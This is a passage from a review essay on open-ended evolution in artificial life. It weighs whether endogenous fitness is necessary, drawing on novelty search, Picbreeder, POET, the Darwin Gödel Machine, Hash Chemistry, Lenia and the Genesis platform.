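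That saves the necessity claim but makes it much weaker. A designer could satisfy it by replacing a score with a threshold, and could still choose and change the test at will. It would also be hard to explain why Hillis's sorting contest doesn't qualify, since the populations there also determined what counted as success. The only difference left would be that Hillis ranked them. The claim would then be that open-ended evolution cannot happen under ranking. That is worth testing, but it would not settle whether open-ended evolution can happen when a designer sets the rule.

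Classifying fitness by authorship is also difficult, because designers write every law of an artificial world. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), thousands of agents share a large grid for a million time steps without a reset. They eat resources that grow back mainly near other resources, and their energy determines whether they reproduce or die. The paper calls its condition for reproduction a minimal criterion. Even in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), where patterns form at random and the longer-lasting ones become common without any test, a designer wrote the function that sets how long each pattern lasts. If writing such rules were enough to make fitness designer-set, no artificial world could have endogenous fitness.

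It is more useful to ask whether the condition could be removed without changing the rest of the world. Soros and colleagues did this in their control runs by switching off the colour test. The creatures still moved, sensed and planted under the same laws, at least until planting decayed. Likewise, the software could be allowed to copy solvers that fail every maze. Energy in the multi-agent world is different, because agents gain it by eating food that others could have eaten, and they die without it. Removing it would change feeding and death as well as reproduction.

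By this standard, the energy-based world has endogenous fitness. In Chromaria and minimal criterion coevolution, the designer sets the fitness criterion, but what it takes to meet it changes with the population. Both are therefore possible counterexamples to the claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness, but neither is one yet. Brant and Stanley describe their method only as a step towards genuinely open-ended algorithms, and Chromaria's colour measure reached its ceiling under the forgiving criterion.

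## Open-ended search with selection run by the designer

Chromaria and minimal criterion coevolution replace a designer's ranking with a pass mark. Other systems keep the ranking but change what it rewards. The designer's software, or a person, still picks the parents, so fitness is not endogenous. But candidates can reproduce because they are different, appeal to somebody or pose a suitable challenge, and not only because they approach a set goal. These systems are also possible counterexamples to the claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness.

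### Dead ends and stepping stones

The case for these systems starts from the weaknesses of a fixed objective, where the designer sets a goal in advance and rewards the search for getting closer to it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such rewards are often deceptive, meaning that following them leads to a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer first has to push the fingers together. A score based on the distance between the fingers would reward pulling, which never works, and penalise pushing.

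Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate forms that lead to a discovery its stepping stones. Selecting forms by their resemblance to the goal may discard these stepping stones, which is also why Soros and Stanley object to ranking. The risk grows as the goal becomes more ambitious. Designers have tried to avoid this problem by keeping populations diverse or by setting a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that a diverse population still follows a misleading score, and that a designer who can choose the right tasks must already know much of the route to the goal.

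However, the argument applies to any strong selection, not only selection by a designer. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that natural selection explains the growth of complexity. They also cite Karl Sigmund's point that strong selection in nature can block an improvement if the steps towards it are harmful. An animal with a costly, half-useful new organ leaves fewer offspring whether or not anybody scores it. Deception is therefore a reason to avoid fixed objectives, but not to expect endogenous fitness to do better.

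### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found:

1. Run the candidate and record a description of its behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Use the average distance to those behaviours as the candidate's score.
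4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores.

The score of a behaviour *x* is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is its *i*th nearest neighbour.

In an invented example, three robots have ended in the same dead end, at (8, 1), (9, 1) and (9, 2), and the goal is behind a wall at (9, 4). One new robot goes deeper into the dead end and stops at (9, 3). Another turns back and stops at (1, 1). Lehman and Stanley used squared distance in their mazes, so with *k* = 2 the first robot scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the second scores (49 + 64)/2 = 56.5. A score for closeness to the goal would favour the first robot, which is 1 unit away, over the second, which is about 8.5 units away.

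Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores on simulated robots with evolving neural networks, keeping everything else the same. They also tried selecting parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
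| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as the closeness score. In the hard maze, the closeness score did no better than chance, because a robot has to move far away from the goal before reaching it. Lehman and Stanley also applied novelty search to a simulated two-legged robot, where it produced better walkers than a conventional score did.

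The result in the unenclosed maze was poor because robots could score well by wandering around outside, a weakness that minimal criteria were meant to fix. A closed maze has the opposite problem, because the robots will eventually run out of new places to reach. Lehman and Stanley expect complexity to grow when the networks can grow, because simple behaviours are limited in number. But this requires a world where complex behaviour has new effects.

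The designer also influences the direction of the search by choosing how to describe behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze could then count as identical, so the search could discard a useful one.

Novelty search has a moving standard without endogenous fitness. A behaviour's score falls as similar ones fill the archive, so the standard changes with the population even though software picks every parent. The archive also makes it harder for the population to repeat a cycle, as the three types of lizard do. If a moving standard is what keeps evolution going, as Taylor's argument suggests, a designer can supply one.

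### People as the selectors

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network of mathematical functions that turned the coordinates of every point into a shade or colour. Visitors picked the most appealing pictures from a set, and the software combined and mutated the networks behind those pictures to produce a new set. Some mutations added new parts to a network, so pictures could become more complex. Visitors could publish a picture when they were satisfied with it, and anyone could then continue breeding from it, which Secretan and colleagues call branching.

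Branching let other people continue evolving a picture after one person got tired. People who breed pictures alone usually stop after 10 to 20 generations, but the average published picture on Picbreeder took about 151 generations, spread over roughly ten earlier sessions. By August 2010, three years after the site opened, visitors had published more than 7,500 pictures, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. Most of the top-rated pictures came from parents that were not top-rated themselves, as one would expect if stepping stones are hard to recognise.

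In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes starting from an alien face that another visitor had bred, hoping to get more alien faces. In some of the offspring, the eyes moved down and became the wheels of a car. Nobody trying to breed a car would have chosen the alien face as a parent.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this idea by turning six published pictures into objectives. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the human visitors with a score for resemblance to the target. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

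| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached the target, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The skull had appeared on Picbreeder after 74 generations of 15 pictures each, or about 1,100 pictures. Each failed run tried about 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a score for resemblance to a skull rarely favored anything like them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate score would have made this problem worse. Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks, because the score rewarded piecemeal corrections. Their networks for the crescent had about 20 functions, compared with seven in the original.

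The comparison is uneven, though, because Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after Picbreeder had produced them, and Picbreeder would probably never produce the same skull again. They accept this and suggest judging an algorithm by whether it keeps finding interesting things, not by whether it can find the same thing twice. But they did not count how many interesting pictures their own runs produced along the way. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that aiming at a distant target is a bad way to reach it, but weaker evidence about whether scoring prevents continuing novelty.

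Picbreeder depended on a small group of enthusiasts. Ten people published more than half of the top-rated pictures, one person published over 2,500 pictures, and most visitors only looked. Additional generations made the networks larger but hardly raised the pictures' ratings (correlation 0.088). After seven years, Stanley counted almost 10,000 pictures, so about three-quarters of them date from the first three years. Publishing may have slowed because people lost interest or because new kinds of picture became harder to find, but these totals don't show which.

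### Problems that change with their solvers

Wang and colleagues' POET evolves problems along with agents that solve them. The problems are obstacle courses, and the agents are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. The software starts with one agent on flat ground and repeats these steps:

1. It makes changed copies of courses on which the resident agent already scores at least 200 points.
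2. It discards any new course on which the agent assigned to it scores below 50 or above 300, because the course is too hard or too easy, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
3. It trains each agent on its own course, by trying small random changes to the network and shifting it towards those that score well.
4. From time to time, it tests agents on one another's courses and copies an agent to another course if it does better than the agent already there.
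5. When there are more than 20 courses, it retires the oldest.

At every time step, the walker's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-100 & \text{if it falls}\\ 130\,\Delta x-5\,\Delta\theta-0.00035\,\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moves forward, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the angle of its body and $\tau$ is the force its motors apply. This reward never changes. The limits of 50 and 300 don't change either, but the courses that fall between them do, because agents get better at walking. POET therefore combines a fixed objective for the agents with a moving standard for the courses.

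Wang and colleagues ran POET three times for up to 25,200 rounds, and each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. POET produced and solved courses much harder than those in the standard version of the walking test, some with gaps at least twice as wide. They then trained new agents directly on each of five courses from POET runs. A score of 230 counts as success, and the best of these agents reached 39.6. The agents typically walked up to an obstacle and froze, because that avoided the penalty for falling.

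Wang and colleagues also trained new agents on steadily harder versions that built up to the same kinds of course, with the same amount of training as POET had used. This often worked for the easier courses but not for the hardest. POET did better because it kept many courses going and let agents move between them, so a skill learned on one course could help on another without anyone having planned it.

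The original POET could not have continued indefinitely. A short list of numbers, including stump height and gap width, described each course, and most of these numbers had a maximum. Wang, Lehman and colleagues acknowledge in *Enhanced POET* (2020) that innovation would eventually dwindle as possible courses ran out. In Taylor's terms, POET's courses were exploratory novelties, because describing a new one only required changing these numbers.

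Enhanced POET replaced the list with a network that generates the landscape, like the networks that generate Picbreeder's pictures. It also changed how novelty is measured. The original measure compared courses by their stumps, gaps and other features. The new one ranks all current and archived agents by their performance on each course, then compares courses by these rankings. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised may rank last on flat ground, where its gait wastes energy, and first among high stumps.

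With five agents, the ranks become the numbers −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If the agents rank in the same order on two courses, the distance between the courses is zero, however different the courses look. If only the best and worst agents change places, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$. The designers still decided to reward novelty, but the agents' abilities now determine which courses count as novel.

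Wang and colleagues describe the result as a definitive demonstration of open-endedness, using a measure of continuing innovation that they developed for the purpose, but every course still rewards an agent for walking forward. In the original POET paper, they had written that the reward function must ultimately change too for the dynamics to be truly open-ended, so by that standard a more varied landscape is not enough.

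The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves agents that write code. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and surrounding code, which the agent can edit to make a child. The software tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks parents from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and agents with few children, so a weak agent may still have descendants. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Runs that always built on the latest agent, without an archive, improved much less.

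These agents play a large part in building their own offspring, but how often they can do so depends partly on their scores on human-written tests. The archive preserves stepping stones, as branching does on Picbreeder, but it doesn't provide new goals. A test with a maximum score of 100% can't reward improvement forever.

### Ranking patterns against one another

*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* describes its method of selection as intrinsic, although software computes a score for every individual. Lenia is a family of cellular automata whose cells take continuous values instead of just 0 or 1. Some of its patterns move around and hold their shape like simple organisms. The study scores each pattern in three ways:

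$$f_1=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|z_i-\bar z|,\qquad f_2=|\bar z-\mathbb{E}[\bar z]|,\qquad f_3=-\sum_{a}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|d-d_a|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is a neural network's compressed description of the pattern at time *i*, and $\bar z$ is the average of these descriptions over *n* time steps. The first score is high if the pattern stays stable, and the second is high if it differs from the average pattern. The third is high if few patterns in an archive have a description $d_a$ similar to the pattern's overall description *d*. The constant $\sigma$ sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar.

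One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A new pattern ranks higher when fewer archived patterns dominate it. A strange but unstable pattern can therefore rank as high as a stable but ordinary one.

The study compared 50 runs of this method with 50 runs that scored only stability. Both versions also used an algorithm that preserves variety. After 2,500 generations, variety was 0.91% higher under the three-part ranking and complexity was 1.06% lower. The study interprets the lower complexity as a sign of more modular structure but did not measure modularity separately. Differences this small are weak evidence of progress towards open-endedness, and the study leaves tests such as activity statistics to future work.

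The study calls the ranking intrinsic because it depends on the system's current state and not on a preset goal, and it uses the same word for novelty search. The standard therefore changes with the system, but fitness is still not endogenous, because the designers could delete the three formulas without changing how each pattern behaves. The same is true of Chromaria's colour test.

### Open-ended or only long-running

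None of these studies used Channon's procedure, so their systems are hard to compare with Geb. Soros and colleagues report a simpler checklist, by Dolson and colleagues, of signs that a system is not open-ended: a lack of change, of novelty, of growing complexity, of ecological diversity and of major transitions.

Novelty search in a closed maze will eventually show the first two signs, and the original POET would have run out of new kinds of obstacle. The Lenia study found slightly less complexity than in its comparison runs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's test scores have a maximum.

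Picbreeder and Enhanced POET are stronger candidates for open-endedness. Picbreeder had no fixed limit on network size, and its networks grew steadily over the generations. Its pictures may also fit the definition of Hughes and colleagues, since someone who had seen only the early pictures could not have predicted the car, but seeing its ancestors makes it easier to understand. However, that definition requires continuing novelty, and Picbreeder's output slowed. Enhanced POET has a much larger space of courses than the original, but its agents can only get better at walking. Both systems ran for a long time and produced things their designers had not foreseen, but no one has shown that either would keep doing so without end.

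The known limits on these systems include a short list of obstacle types, a reward that never changes, a maze with a limited number of places and a shortage of volunteers. These limits have little to do with who selects the parents, and a designer could remove some of them and still run the selection. Tierra and Echo also stopped short of open-ended evolution, although nobody scored their organisms, so any argument against selection by a designer that rests on stalling applies equally to endogenous fitness.

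### Human choosers and human culture

A defender of endogenous fitness can reply that the novelty in these systems comes from people. Picbreeder's visitors already knew what faces and cars look like, and Stanley shows that nearly all random pictures from the same kind of network are dull. POET's designers supplied the ground, the walker and the kinds of obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a language model trained on human writing. On this view, such systems depend on ideas they did not produce, and they will stop producing novelty when those ideas run out.

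Woolley and Stanley partly answer this. Visitors who came to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind often found it frustrating, and even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Human foresight therefore can't explain the discoveries, but human taste still might. People can recognise a promising face without being able to plan how to breed it, and Picbreeder would have produced nothing like its actual collection if visitors had chosen at random.

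A stronger answer is that human culture also depends on people's choices. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues count culture as a second case of open-ended evolution. People learn practices from one another, change them and pass on the results. Someone who fishes by throwing a rock might tie a fibre to the rock so they can pull it back, then join several fibres into a net. Borg and colleagues stress that people can plan and that new ideas may come from rational thought. If deliberate selection made open-ended evolution impossible, culture could not be an example of it.

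Not all cultural selection is deliberate, however. Borg and colleagues describe communities that remove the poisons from cassava without understanding why their method works. Such a practice may spread because it keeps people healthy, which is closer to natural selection than to a designer's choice. Culture mixes both kinds of selection, and nobody can remove one to see whether the other would be enough for open-ended evolution.

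Comparing humans with other apes suggests that what a population can retain matters at least as much as who selects. Borg and colleagues support the view that apes mostly reinvent behaviours that any of them could have discovered alone, which keeps their culture within fixed bounds. Humans can copy know-how they could not have invented and then build on it. On this account, apes and humans both choose what to do, but they differ in what they can copy and retain. Picbreeder's branching and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also preserve earlier discoveries for others to build on.

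Culture still differs from these systems because its selectors are part of what evolves. People who grow up with nets want better nets, and an invention can create a need that nobody had before. Picbreeder's visitors brought most of their tastes from outside the site, and POET's walkers can't change what counts as walking well. Soros and colleagues ask what a system has to be independent of to count as open-ended. If culture is open-ended, a system doesn't have to be independent of deliberate human selection. Open-ended evolution may still be impossible under a standard fixed from outside, since in culture people's standards change along with the things they choose.

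## Why worlds with endogenous fitness stop producing novelty

Tierra and Echo stalled even though no designer scored their organisms. *Digital Genesis* (2015) describes this as a common pattern, in which an initial burst of interesting activity is followed by a state with no qualitative change. If worlds stall for the same reason with or without a designer's score, the score may not have been the obstacle.

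### Limits built into organisms and their surroundings

Taylor reviewed many of these worlds in 2014. The worlds may have been too small and run too briefly, but Taylor thinks several features of their design also limited the novelty they produced.

Most worlds fix what an organism is. In Echo an organism is always a chromosome and a store of resources, and in Tierra it is always a string of code with its own processor. Evolution can vary these forms but can't replace them, whereas on Earth single cells became parts of multicellular bodies. A Tierran program could not become a team of parallel processes until Thearling and Ray added that ability in 1994. Most worlds also fix how genes are decoded. Tierra's processor never evolves, so no lineage can find a better way to encode a complicated organism.

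A fixed set of actions blocks novelty in a similar way. PolyWorld's agents can move, turn, eat, mate, attack, light up and focus their vision. Mutations can change when they do these things but cannot add an eighth action. Living things escape this limit because their parts have properties that selection did not originally favour, whereas simulated parts usually have only the properties that a designer gave them. In an animal, a part that evolved to pull on a limb might also respond slightly to light, and its descendants could become eyes. Taylor calls such a part a "transdomain bridge" in a later paper on evolutionary innovations.

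The environment is often inert as well. A location in Tierra's memory does nothing until a program acts on it, so programs have little around them to exploit. Taylor contrasts this with the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s, whose jointed bodies obeyed simulated Newtonian mechanics. When pairs of them fought over a cube, they could push and block each other in many ways that nobody had specified in advance. Taylor ranks these contests among the most impressive results in virtual evolution. But Sims selected the creatures using a score he designed, so a rich environment with imposed fitness produced more striking behaviour than poorer environments with endogenous fitness.

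Finally, most of the worlds in the review held a few hundred or a few thousand individuals, and even Avida's largest populations had only about 12,000. Surveys of wild species suggest that a population typically needs about 5,000 individuals to survive, although biologists dispute the figure. Small populations lose useful variants by chance. They also leave little room for food chains, because each grazer needs many plants and each predator needs many grazers.

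Removing all these limits would take a lot of computation. A designer could specify only the smallest parts and let everything else emerge from them, but *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) shows how quickly this would exhaust a computer's resources. If each unit consists of *m* units from the level below, a unit at level *k* contains $m^k$ of the smallest parts. With *m* = 100, a unit at level 4 contains 100 million parts. A world of a billion parts has room for only ten such units, so few that chance would largely replace selection.

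Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that simulations with many levels need "shortcuts", which are hand-written rules for things that would otherwise have to emerge. Ready-made individuals, copying by the software and designer-set fitness are all shortcuts, and each rules out some kinds of novelty. But the researchers think designer-set fitness can be compatible with open-endedness if organisms interact so that an organism's success depends on which others are around it.

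### Matter that organisms must compete for

Taylor's remaining explanation is about what organisms are made of. Tierra supplies new instructions for every child, so programs never have to take them from one another. If matter is conserved, organisms become a resource for one another.

Suppose each of the invented grazers is made of ten units of sugar, in a closed world that contains 10,000 units. Once there are 900 grazers, their bodies hold 9,000 units and only 1,000 remain on the ground. A mutant that can eat other grazers then gains access to most of the sugar in the world. Its success favours speed or armour in its prey, and scavengers can live on what it leaves behind. The more common a species becomes, the more sugar there is to gain by eating it. None of this happens if the software makes bodies from nothing, because a mutant gets no sugar from eating another grazer.

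Conservation could therefore supply both the moving standard and the new opportunities that open-ended evolution seems to need. There is some experimental support for this. In *Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) used Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are short programs. They varied the supply of instructions and found a concentration at which evolutionary activity was highest. Activity also increased when they optimized the proportions of the different instructions. In *Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution*, Hoverd and Stepney added an energy model to an existing simulation called Sticky Feet and measured greater diversity. These results are encouraging, but a world with more activity and diversity can still stop producing novelty later.

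Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, brought conservation to Lenia. In ordinary Lenia, a formula makes each cell's value rise or fall according to its surroundings, so matter can appear from nothing. Flow-Lenia uses the formula's output *U* as a measure of how attractive each place is, and moves the existing matter accordingly. For a single kind of matter, the velocity is

$$F=(1-\alpha)\nabla U-\alpha\nabla A$$

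where *A* is the amount of matter in a cell and $\nabla$ gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up. Matter therefore moves towards attractive places until they become crowded, and then spreads out. The total never changes.

Genes travel with the matter. When matter with different genes flows into the same cell, the software picks one set of genes at random, favouring larger inflows, and all the matter in the cell takes on those genes. A creature can therefore replace the genes in another creature's matter with its own. Plantec and colleagues chose this rule because it makes creatures compete. Averaging the genes would have created a new mixture at every contact.

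### Taking the score away

Anushka Sharma built Genesis to find out what happens when a fitness score disappears completely. The platform's July 2026 papers, *Genesis* and *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, describe a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which two simulated chemicals react and spread. It holds 512 agents. Each agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy, and its genome determines whether it moves, secretes or does nothing. A genome *G* of length |*G*| has a metabolic cost of

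$$M(G)=0.005\,|G|^{1.5}+\sum_k\gamma_k f_k(G)$$

where the sum adds charges for other features of the genome.

As described earlier, the software rejects offspring whose cost is too high, and a regulator adjusts this limit to keep most of the population viable:

$$\lambda(t+1)=\lambda(t)+0.01\,\bigl(V_{\text{target}}-V(t)\bigr)$$

*V* is the viable share of the population and $\lambda$ is the setting that the regulator changes. Sharma calls $\lambda$ the intensity of the constraint, but the formula raises it when too few agents are viable, so the regulator can keep the population stable only if a higher $\lambda$ loosens the constraint. Another component, the "artificial immune system", keeps an archive of genotypes that differ in behaviour. It removes members of lineages that have become too dominant and puts archived genotypes back into the population when novelty falls too low.

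The main experiment started with a score for gathering energy and reduced its weight to zero over 2,000 generations. Seven of twelve runs, each lasting 10,000 generations, remained active without the score. A run counted as active if, typically, at least a tenth of its genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. With only twelve runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Removing either the archive or the regulator raised the failure rate to over 90%.

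But in all seven active runs, a measure of behavioural complexity levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma counts a run as open-ended only if complexity keeps rising, and acknowledges in *Genesis* that no experiment has met this standard.

The next experiment let agents change their environment by secreting a lasting chemical. Secretion carried a penalty in all 20 runs, but in half of them the software did not release the chemical. This control separated the effect of the chemical from the penalty for secreting it. Complexity did not grow in either version, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally simple in both. However, the chemical could affect agents only as a signal, whereas a beaver's dam changes where other species can live and what they can eat. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether complexity can grow only if agents can change their environment in such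 ways.

Sharma then replaced the genome with a network that can grow. In a later version, where environments also evolve, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. When Sharma capped them at 52 nodes, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations, with three species instead of twelve. The result fits Taylor's point about fixed structure and Soros and Stanley's condition that phenotypes must be able to grow without limit, but these tests used only one random seed. The agents performed about as well after losing 80% of their connections. Sharma concludes that the network's function is widely distributed, but many of the connections might have been useless.

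### Selection under another name

Sharma denies that the regulator and the archive amount to a hidden fitness function, arguing that the regulator adjusts how hard it is to survive "without encoding any preference over which behaviours survive" and that all the mechanisms regulate viability and diversity rather than performance.

The denial is partly correct, because nobody specified a behaviour for the agents to evolve. Nobody specifies one in novelty search either, but Taylor points out that novelty search still has an evaluation function outside the organisms, which includes its method of calculating novelty. The Genesis archive also relies on calculating novelty. It can bring back a lineage that had died out in its world and remove members of a lineage because that lineage is doing well. In both cases, software overrides the reproductive success that resulted from the agents' actions.

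Both mechanisms have counterparts in nature. When a population crashes, the survivors usually find more food, and seeds can lie dormant for years before they grow. These effects come from the food supply and the seeds themselves, whereas in Genesis they come from special-purpose code, which Sharma could switch off while leaving the rest of the world in place. By the standard used earlier for Chromaria's colour test, both mechanisms are therefore part of the designer's selection.

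A more serious problem is that Genesis still ranks its agents. According to *Genesis*, the agents that survive are those that do best on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, under the same kind of dominance ranking that the study of Lenia patterns used. Banzhaf and colleagues had warned that removing explicit fitness is sometimes only a change of name, as when "increasing a score" becomes "accumulating energy". Later versions of Genesis also use "fitness sharing" to protect new kinds of network from "fitter incumbents". In the next planned experiment, worlds with different physical laws will reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, so a score chosen by the designer will determine how much each world reproduces.

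Genesis therefore stopped selecting on a single number, but it did not test evolution under endogenous fitness alone. Its ablations suggest that, in this world, removing more of the designer's control makes evolution more likely to fail. Complexity still hit a ceiling with that control in place, which suggests that the genome and the environment are the more likely cause.

### A fixed score and unlimited combinations

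Hash Chemistry takes the opposite approach to Genesis: it keeps a fixed score but lets evolving things grow to any size. Sayama (2018), in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution*, reasons that if only a finite number of types can exist, evolution will eventually find one that no other can beat. Sayama's solution is to let types combine, since 1,000 types can form 500,500 pairs, about 167 million groups of three and about $3\times10^{23}$ groups of ten.

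A world like this needs a way to score groups of any size. Sayama used a hash function, a standard piece of code that turns any data into a number. The number looks random, but the same data always give the same number *h*, which Sayama converted into a fitness between 0 and 1:

$$f=\frac{h \bmod m}{m}$$

where *m* is a large constant. Particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. The software repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles and scores it. It deletes the whole group with probability $1-f$, and it copies the group with a probability that rises with *f* and falls as the area becomes crowded. Individual particles sometimes change type.

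In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, all 1,000 single types soon appeared, but the number of different groups that had reproduced kept rising almost linearly. The average size of the groups that reproduced also rose, but only from about 3.4 particles at step 100 to 4.3 at the end.

Sayama then replaced the hash function with random numbers, so that the same group received a different score each time. The particles died out in all 100 runs. When Sayama raised the average random score to prevent this, new groups appeared about three times as fast as in the original experiment, but their average size stopped growing. Selection was therefore necessary for the growth in the size of groups but not for the constant supply of new ones. This is another reason not to treat novelty alone as evidence of open-ended evolution.

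Sayama (2024), in *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, simplified the model by removing space. Two random groups from the population meet, and the software copies the one with the higher hash score. In 100 runs, this formula described the average size of the groups that reproduced better than one with a ceiling:

$$n(t)=1.48\ln t-5.82$$

The average rose from about one particle at step 100 to about 5.5 at step 2,000. Sayama calls this growth unbounded, but it is very slow. By the formula, each additional particle takes about as long to arrive as the whole run up to that point. Logarithmic growth also fails Bedau and colleagues' condition for calling a quantity unbounded.

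Even so, this version has neither endogenous fitness nor a moving standard, because the software makes all the copies and a given group's score never changes. Yet size kept growing for as long as Sayama ran the model, while complexity in Genesis levelled off even though Genesis has no single overall score. The comparison suggests that the number of things that can evolve matters more than where fitness comes from, but it doesn't establish this, because the two systems differ in almost every other way and complexity is measured differently in each.

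A critic could dismiss this growth because a group with a high hash value can't do anything that a group with a low value can't. Changing one particle gives an unrelated score, so finding a good group doesn't help evolution find a better one. Evolution finds larger high-scoring groups because most of the untried groups are large, and no group develops an ability that later groups build on. Sayama acknowledges that the hash function is only a convenient substitute for a more meaningful way of evaluating groups. Hash Chemistry therefore shows that evolving things can keep getting larger under a fixed score, but not that they can keep acquiring new abilities.

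### When the score stops mattering

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the whole family of models and extends the newest one. In this version, an individual is a connected patch of coloured cells on a grid. The software picks two cells at random and compares the hash scores of their patches. It then copies the winning patch over the loser's position, and some cells die or mutate.

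The first experiment tested whether interactions between patches increase novelty. In some contests, the software scored the two patches as a pair, so a patch could beat one opponent and lose to another regardless of its own score. Evolution explored the most patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, patterns stayed small and simple. Limiting contests to nearby patches helped patterns grow larger. So some ecological interaction increased novelty even in a model built around a fixed score.

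Enlarging the grid had a less welcome effect. On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical patches stayed at two or three cells over 20,000 steps, although new patterns kept appearing. On many of the larger grids, a single patch grew until it filled about 65% of the space. It won by being large, because a patch with *s* of the *N* living cells takes part in a contest with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{s}{N}\right)^2$$

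A patch with half of the cells therefore takes part in 75% of contests, and each contest is another chance to be copied. As average size rose in these worlds, the average hash score tended to fall. Success now depended on occupying space, which no formula rewarded directly, as well as on the designers' score, and this led to a monopoly.

This complicates Taylor's point about small populations. A larger world can hold more kinds of organism, but it can also give one kind enough room to take over. On grids whose edges wrapped around, so that no patch lost cells at a boundary, a giant patch took over in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on grids only 200 cells wide.

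### Lenia without a breeder

In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) found a similar problem in a world where nobody scored the organisms. Earlier work on Lenia had used a breeder, a person or a program, to save promising patterns, mutate them and choose which to continue. This produced the "Aquarium lineage", whose members could swarm, emit smaller patterns and develop into different forms. Chan wanted to match and improve on these results without a breeder.

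The new world was a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells, each with its own copy of 135 genes. Patterns reproduced only by splitting into copies of themselves, and they survived only if they held together and kept their space. Chan started each run with a self-replicating member of the Aquarium lineage. In some runs, the software also changed the genes in the interiors of patterns that grew too large, to slow their growth.

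| Mutation rate | Penalty for large patterns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | Copies filled the world, with no sign of further evolution |
| High | No | Diverse patterns appeared, then a fast-growing, flickering "goo" took over |
| Normal | Yes | Some new variants appeared, then everything died out or expanding patterns took over |
| High | Yes | Hardier expanding patterns quickly took over |

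Chan concludes that the simulations did not achieve open-ended evolution, mainly because expanding patterns destroyed the existing diversity. The penalty did not prevent this, because some patterns evolved to expand without effectively triggering it. Some abilities of the Aquarium lineage reappeared before the expanding patterns took over.

Selection by a breeder therefore seems to have produced more in Lenia than endogenous fitness did. The comparison was not controlled, since the breeding had a long history and included at least one change to the rules. But a breeder has an advantage, because it can discard a pattern that would otherwise overrun everything else.

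Chan suggests conserving matter so that patterns can't expand without limit, and making creatures collect energy to survive. In an early Flow-Lenia run that Chan describes, 144 species competed for a fixed amount of matter. Some seemed to form alliances, and conservation did not stop a few species and alliances from eventually dominating the world. Chan also warns that conservation may limit what Lenia can produce.

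### Exhaustion and takeover

A world can stop producing novelty because evolution has already produced everything its organisms can become. Taylor's fixed bodies and actions and Sayama's argument about finite possibilities both explain this well. The best evidence is the ceiling in Genesis and the stagnation after Sharma capped the networks, although the latter result comes from a single seed.

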